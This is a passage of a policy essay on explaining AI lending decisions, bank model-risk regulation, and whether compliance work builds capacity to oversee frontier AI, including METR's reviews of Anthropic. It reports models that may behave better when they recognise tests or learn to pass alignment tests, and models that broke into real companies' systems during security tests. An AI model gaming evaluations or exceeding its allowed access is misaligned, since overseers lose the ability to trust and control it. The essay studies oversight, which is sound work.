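Findings from late 2026 may reduce that last problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable individually. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for other models,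 researchers could study the neurons themselves and rely less on an approximation. They would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce a refusal.

No bank, insurer or hospital appears to have published a case of using these methods to explain a decision about a customer or patient. The nearest commercial example is probably a filter that Goodfire built for the Japanese company Rakuten, whose businesses include a bank. The filter monitors a language model's internal activity to detect personal data in messages, but it doesn't explain any decision.

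Karvonen and Marks came closer to what a lender might want. They found the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, neutralised them, and cut the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points. But they could do this only with open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

### The gap in American guidance

The main US guidance on bank models, SR 26-2, gives banks little indication of how much of this their supervisors expect. It covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates" and leaves out generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes a footnote in the guidance, which says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. A lender that used a language model to refuse an applicant would still have to give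 her accurate reasons.

When the OCC announced the exclusion on 17 April 2026, it wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The best guide to the questions it might include is a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published on 1 May. In it, one of the Fed's vice chairs asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, and how supervisors should apply their expectations about outside suppliers to AI tools that banks buy.

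Bank regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

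The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework on 4 November. Its title refers to "super intelligence", the government's term for AI since an executive order that autumn. The framework has 16 components, including testing, documentation and supplier risk, and applies mostly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and had a person review and approve it.

Explainability has a small part in the OCC's supervisory framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it as one of about nine factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a particular use, along with whether the decision is reversible and how much the system can do by itself. The OCC acknowledges that an opaque system may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but says the bank's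 legal obligations stay the same.

The OCC puts more weight on what a system has permission to do than on how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This makes sense for payments but is less convincing for credit, because a model that only drafts recommendations can effectively decide who gets a loan if loan officers nearly always accept them.

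Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Banks still have good reason to read it, since their examiners may be using it.

### Singapore, Britain and the European Union

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The guidelines expressly cover generative AI and agents, which the American agencies left out. Institutions would have to keep an inventory of their AI, rate the risk of each use, and apply controls, including explainability, in proportion to that risk. The proposal doesn't prescribe a method for explaining a language model.

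Britain has no special rules for generative AI in finance, but its definition of a model is wider than the American one. Under the PRA's principles, a model's output can be qualitative, so a system that writes a credit assessment can count as a model. Its lack of explainability would then affect its risk rating. For firms that the principles don't cover, the FCA relies on existing duties, such as treating retail customers well and naming the senior managers responsible for each part of the business.

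The EU is the only one of the four to put a general duty on the companies that make the models. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose AI models have had to give documentation to firms that build systems on them, including details of the model's design, size, acceptable uses and type of training data, while protecting trade secrets. A bank that builds its own lending assistant on a supplier's model could ask for this documentation. The bank could use it to help decide whether the model suits the task, but not to find out why the assistant refused an applicant.

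European financial firms can also use the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. An auditor could use these rights to examine the supplier's security or its records of changes. The rights probably would not give a bank access to a language model's internals, and the bank probably would not have anyone who could interpret them.

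### A supplier's closed model

Most banks that use a leading language model can send it text and read its replies, but they can't see its internal activity. They also may not see its full written reasoning or know when the supplier has changed the model. If the supplier retires the model, a bank can't rerun an old decision that a customer disputes, however good its logs are.

The article on regulatory silence argues that validation before use is "nearly impossible" for such tools, because suppliers update them continuously and staff keep finding new uses. This is too pessimistic for a narrow task, where a bank can ask for a fixed version, test it on past loan files, and repeat the test before accepting a new version. The argument is more persuasive for a general assistant that thousands of employees use however they like.

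American regulators may soon make it easier for banks to buy from a supplier that keeps its methods secret. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance from September under which, if a young technology company isn't permitted to share some information a bank requests, the bank may decide that other factors make up for the gap. The bank would remain liable for what the supplier does on its behalf. The guidance, like SR 26-2, would be non-binding, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

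That leaves the bank with most of the risk of a model it can't inspect. The article on unanswered questions says that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and that new standard terms allow insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The September draft could help by letting banks work through a consortium on supplier risk. A group of banks has a better chance than a single bank of getting a supplier to disclose more, or of paying for a thorough independent test.

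Google has argued that tests of outcomes should come first, much as Ghassemi and colleagues did for hospitals. Google sells AI models to banks, so it has an obvious interest in this position, and such tests don't show a refused applicant why they were refused.

The bank can get some evidence about causes without examining the model's internals. Suppose it suspects that the overlooked account explains the agent's refusal, so it runs the application 20 times as it was and 20 times with the correct income. If the agent refuses 16 times in the first set and three in the second, the income figure made a large difference. The same test would work for a name or a postcode. But it can only show the effects of details the bank thinks to change, and a lender that refuses thousands of people a week would need to automate it.

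A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to read the applicant's bank statements and fill in her income, and using a scorecard to make the decision. The reasons in her letter would then come from the scorecard's points. If the income was wrong, she could spot the error and prove it with a payslip.

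## Whether compliance builds the capacity to oversee advanced AI

A lender can use a scorecard instead of a language model to make credit decisions. The companies that build the most capable models can't substitute a simpler system, because customers want those models to plan, write code and act with little supervision. Somebody therefore has to find out whether the models are safe, and stop them if they aren't.

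Oversight capacity is the ability to detect that an AI system is unsafe and to act on it. It requires skilled staff, tests that can reveal faults, access to the model and its records, reviewers who don't answer to the developer, and someone with the authority to switch the system off. Strength in one of these does little to make up for the lack of another. For example, a skilled reviewer who can't see the logs will miss any faults recorded there, and finding a fault doesn't improve safety if nobody has to fix it.

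Banks, insurers and hospitals already pay people to explain and check models, often because regulations require it. That work might train people and build institutions that could later oversee advanced AI. It might also use people and money that would otherwise have gone to preparing for that oversight.

### What it took to review Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a reviewer has to check. The part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, makes eight main claims. These include that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations.

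A credit model gives an applicant the same score whether or not a validator is watching, but an advanced model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also accepts that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they get bigger, so last year's results may not apply to this year's model.

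Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the non-profit evaluator METR, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

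The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they had seen only the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

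By then, Anthropic had agreed to much fuller access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Six people now have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove sensitive details.

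Those details can be most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw everything might not reach the same estimate.

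Fuller access also revealed a disagreement. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Preparing records for a reviewer can uncover problems before the review begins. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling records for METR in August came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned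 roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

Some of the work of overseeing advanced AI is much more ordinary. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which a bank validator could have caught too. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had since appeared.

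### How a bank's validation team compares

| Part of oversight capacity | Bank's validation team | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People who know statistics, lending and the rules | Six people on site who specialise in advanced models |
| Methods | Rerunning the model on changed records; comparing predictions with repayments | Capability tests, data on the pace of research, review of the company's own evidence |
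| Access | Full for the bank's own models, often poor for a supplier's | Like an employee's, with limits on what METR can publish |
| Independence | Bank employees who didn't build the model, with a public supervisor outside | A separate non-profit with social ties to AI companies |
| Authority | Managers or a supervisor can force a change | None, unless the company acts on the findings |

The bank has better methods for measuring risk than AI developers do, because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Nobody has an equivalent record for an AI system that might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies report results on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

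But bank validators have a similar problem with explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that one limit of current tools is the lack of a universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. Validators who have learned to check a model's repayment forecasts haven't necessarily learned to check the explanations for those forecasts.

On access, a bank that buys a language model from Anthropic will see much less of it than METR does.

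Banking has most to offer on independence and authority. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

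Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the point about authority still seems right. METR can't order Anthropic to stop training a model, but it can publish an alarming conclusion, which would embarrass the company and might prompt a regulator to act. A bank supervisor can act on unsafe practices itself, though it often can't publish what it finds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. This is decent evidence that oversight of advanced AI can borrow from banking. But the precedent is an arrangement for supervision and owes little to software that explains credit scores.

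### The case that compliance builds capacity

Model risk rules give banks a reason to pay people to find faults in their colleagues' work. Without them, a bank might not give a validator enough authority to delay a profitable model. A validator who has spent five years asking developers difficult questions has learned a habit that an AI company could use. The METR review of the staff survey suggests that at least some technical skills carry over too.

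Inventories are another plausible benefit of compliance. A bank that lists its models, with an owner and a use for each, knows what to switch off when something goes wrong. Anthropic's missing transcripts look like an inventory failure, since the company hadn't known which of its tests had internet access. The fourth incident was apparently hard to find mainly because staff didn't know where to look. An inventory might have helped them find it sooner, though it wouldn't have explained why the model behaved as it did.

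Compliance also gives supervisors a reason to build their own tools. The clearest example is BIS's *Project Noor*, which the BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong runs with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA. It is meant to produce a prototype that supervisors can use to check how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is, so that they could form their own view instead of relying on the bank's explanation. BIS says that supervisors have no common, practical playbook for this, and that Noor isn't meant to set binding standards.

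Noor's stated uses, such as explaining mortgage decisions, card limits and fraud alerts, are close to those of the tools sold to banks. If the project works, it will help with these uses first. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that the organisations will also work with AI firms, and that supervisors need enough technical literacy to challenge a model, even if they couldn't build one. BIS still listed Noor as ongoing in its August 2025 update, which gave aims but no results.

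A second BIS project, *Project AISE*, uses synthetic data on retail payments to test how supervisors could use AI in their own work. Staff who use AI every day may get better at spotting its mistakes, but learning to use a tool is different from learning to test someone else's. Neither project page is evidence that supervisors have hired more people who can do that testing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training existing staff will be hard, since even interpretable models can be difficult to understand.

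In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain. A company that could see inside its models could sell AI for these uses. Amodei expected Anthropic to seek this commercial advantage, and invited competitors to invest in interpretability if they didn't want Anthropic to have it. On this view, legal requirements to explain decisions give companies a commercial reason to fund research that might one day reveal a dangerous model.

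The argument works only if the lender needs what the research produces. A lender can already meet the rule with a scorecard, or with SHAP and a list of reason codes, both of which are far cheaper than tracing what happens inside a language model. Demand for real interpretability therefore depends on whether anyone checks that the reasons are accurate, because the market will mostly supply plausible reasons if those are enough.

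Public research funding gives the argument a little support. Vector Institute's *About AIXPERT* describes a 17-partner project on explainable and accountable AI, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme and the Swiss government. The project covers generative AI and agents, so not all explainability funding is going to older scoring models. But one project can't show how explainability funding is divided overall, or whether regulation is the reason for it.

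### The case that it displaces capacity

Critics can point out that none of the rules sets a test of accuracy for explanations. A compliance manager with a fixed budget will probably pay for better documents, which an examiner will read, rather than for a test that might show the documents are wrong. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, call on policymakers to challenge post hoc explanations.

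In the British survey from October, far more firms had AI policies than reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. This is consistent with policies crowding out monitoring, but doesn't prove it. Firms may write the policy first and add monitoring later, or some of the systems may be too trivial to need it.

The claim that attribution skills transfer poorly has better support, because SHAP is so hard to apply to a language model's answers. METR's reviewers would rarely use expertise in choosing reference points for credit applicants. But attribution is only part of a validator's job. Validators can also change one fact and rerun the system, or plant a fault to see whether anyone finds it, and both methods work on language models as well as on scorecards.

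It is much harder to tell whether scarce experts and budgets go to the wrong models. A bank that stopped validating its card model would probably spend the savings elsewhere in the bank or pay them out to shareholders, and it would not give them to a group like METR that evaluates advanced AI. Validation spending therefore seems unlikely to take money from work on the most advanced systems, although a bank might well move its own budget from old credit models to new language models.

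People hired for compliance work can later move to advanced AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that banks hire 20 people who would otherwise have worked on advanced AI, and the same demand draws 60 newcomers into model validation. If a third of the newcomers later move to advanced AI, the field replaces the 20 it lost. If only a tenth move, it gets six. The two sides in effect disagree about that fraction and about how long the move takes. Timing matters because people who take five years to retrain would not help much if advanced AI became dangerous within two.

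The money now going into frontier evaluation comes from sources other than compliance. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, that averages at least $400 million a year. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and Anthropic expects its knowledge of how they use models to inform the evaluations. Experience with ordinary corporate AI may therefore help with evaluating frontier models, though the evidence is a partner's announcement of plans. Accenture also earns money when clients adopt AI, which makes it less than ideal as an independent judge.

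If both companies spend as much as they expect to, AI developers might draw people out of bank compliance, the reverse of what the critics fear.

Vendors have also changed their products. Fiddler now scores language models' answers in addition to explaining credit models. Its staff apparently weren't confined to credit models, which is some evidence against displacement. But the score doesn't show what caused an answer, so the company may have moved to newer models without getting much closer to overseeing them.

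None of this evidence measures displacement directly. Surveys of policies, research grants and new products show what firms are doing now, but the argument is about what the same people would have done without the rules. A direct study would have to follow particular experts and budgets before and after a change in those rules.

### The loosening of American rules as a test

The United States made such a change in April 2026, when bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a looser version. The OCC had already begun loosening in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year. Banks should now lose some capacity if compliance builds it, or have validators to spare for harder problems if compliance mostly uses it up.

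| What to measure | If compliance was building capacity | If compliance was displacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Validators at US banks | Fewer jobs, and few moves into harder AI work | More time on language models and agents, or moves to AI evaluators |
| Planted faults that validators catch | Fewer | As many, or more |
| Spending on tests of generative AI | Grows no faster than in countries that kept their rules | Grows faster than in those countries |
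| Vendors' sales | Validation tools decline with nothing better to replace them | Documentation tools decline and testing tools grow |

Where validators go next and what share of planted faults they catch are more informative than the number of validators alone, because both sides could accept that the number will fall. The share of faults caught measures what a bank can do. Each year, a bank could give its validators the same kind of altered credit model, along with a language model that has a known flaw, and compare the results.

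A study would also need a comparison group for American banks. Canadian banks are probably a good choice, because Canada's new guideline takes effect in May 2027 and tightens expectations just as the American ones loosen. They differ from American banks in other ways, so a researcher would want several years of data from before the change. Comparing American banks just above and below $30 billion in assets would probably work less well. The new American guidance is aimed mainly at the larger banks, but it is unenforceable for both groups, so the difference between them may be small.

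Other events will make the results hard to interpret. If banks start testing language models more, they may be responding to the OCC's November framework or just using more language models. Critics of the old rules could then cite the increase as proof that they were right, even though it had little to do with their criticism.

A smaller test will begin in hospitals on 28 December, when suppliers will no longer have to provide model cards. If the cards built capacity, hospitals should have more trouble learning how a tool was trained and tested, but little will change if ONC is right that hardly anyone used them. A researcher could also look at how well hospitals catch problems, such as how quickly they notice that a sepsis model has started to miss patients.

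It is too early to see results from any of this, because banks often keep validation policies for years after a rule changes, and someone who leaves a bank in 2027 might not start work at an AI evaluator until 2029.

### Requirements that would carry over

A rule is more likely to build useful capacity if it requires firms to run a test they could fail. A regulator could require lenders to run FinRegLab's perturbation test on each reason printed in a letter and on features the letter left out, then compare the effects. Staff would have to decide what to change, what counts as failure and what to do about it. They would need the same judgement to test whether a name or a postcode affects an AI agent's recommendation.

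A lender that knows the measure in advance can game such a test by picking the explanation method that scores best on it, much as an AI company can train a model to pass an alignment test. A regulator could let an outsider choose the measure, or keep some test cases secret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest requiring several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough for a complex model. That would help only if the lender had to report the cases where the methods disagreed.

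Reviewers' access to a supplier's model needs to be in the rules or the contract before something goes wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some countries require an independent third party to validate certain models, which is difficult when the supplier won't explain how its model works. A regulator could make minimum access a condition of using a supplier's model for important decisions. For a language model, this might mean a fixed version, complete logs and the right to run thousands of altered cases through it. Suppliers would object that this exposes trade secrets, and some might stop selling to banks. The reviewer could keep the details confidential, as METR does.

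METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic would be useful in banking too. When Anthropic redacts a review, METR can disclose this and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. A bank that receives a supplier's validation report usually can't tell what the supplier left out. Requiring the same disclosure for these reports would take very little work.

Cotra would go further and have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods and learn whether they work, outside scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Banks would benefit too. FinRegLab's comparison of explainability tools would have been more useful to buyers if it had named the vendors, though some vendors might then have refused to take part.

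Tests and access don't settle who can act on the results. A regulator could require firms to write down in advance which findings would lead them to restrict or switch off a system, and who would decide. For example, a bank might agree to suspend an agent if changing an applicant's name alters more than 1% of its recommendations. AI developers could set similar limits for their own models. But in its review, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, so someone other than the developer may have to judge when a limit has been reached.

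Illinois's frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits should create steady, paid work for people who can examine advanced systems, some of whom could come from bank validation or accounting.

Auditors will need criteria to audit against. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Cotra worries about going straight to verification when companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and would put more effort into producing evidence first. There is a little over a year to do that before the Illinois audits begin. Without that evidence, an auditor could confirm that a developer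 had followed every step of its written safety framework and still not know whether the developer's monitoring would catch a dangerous model.
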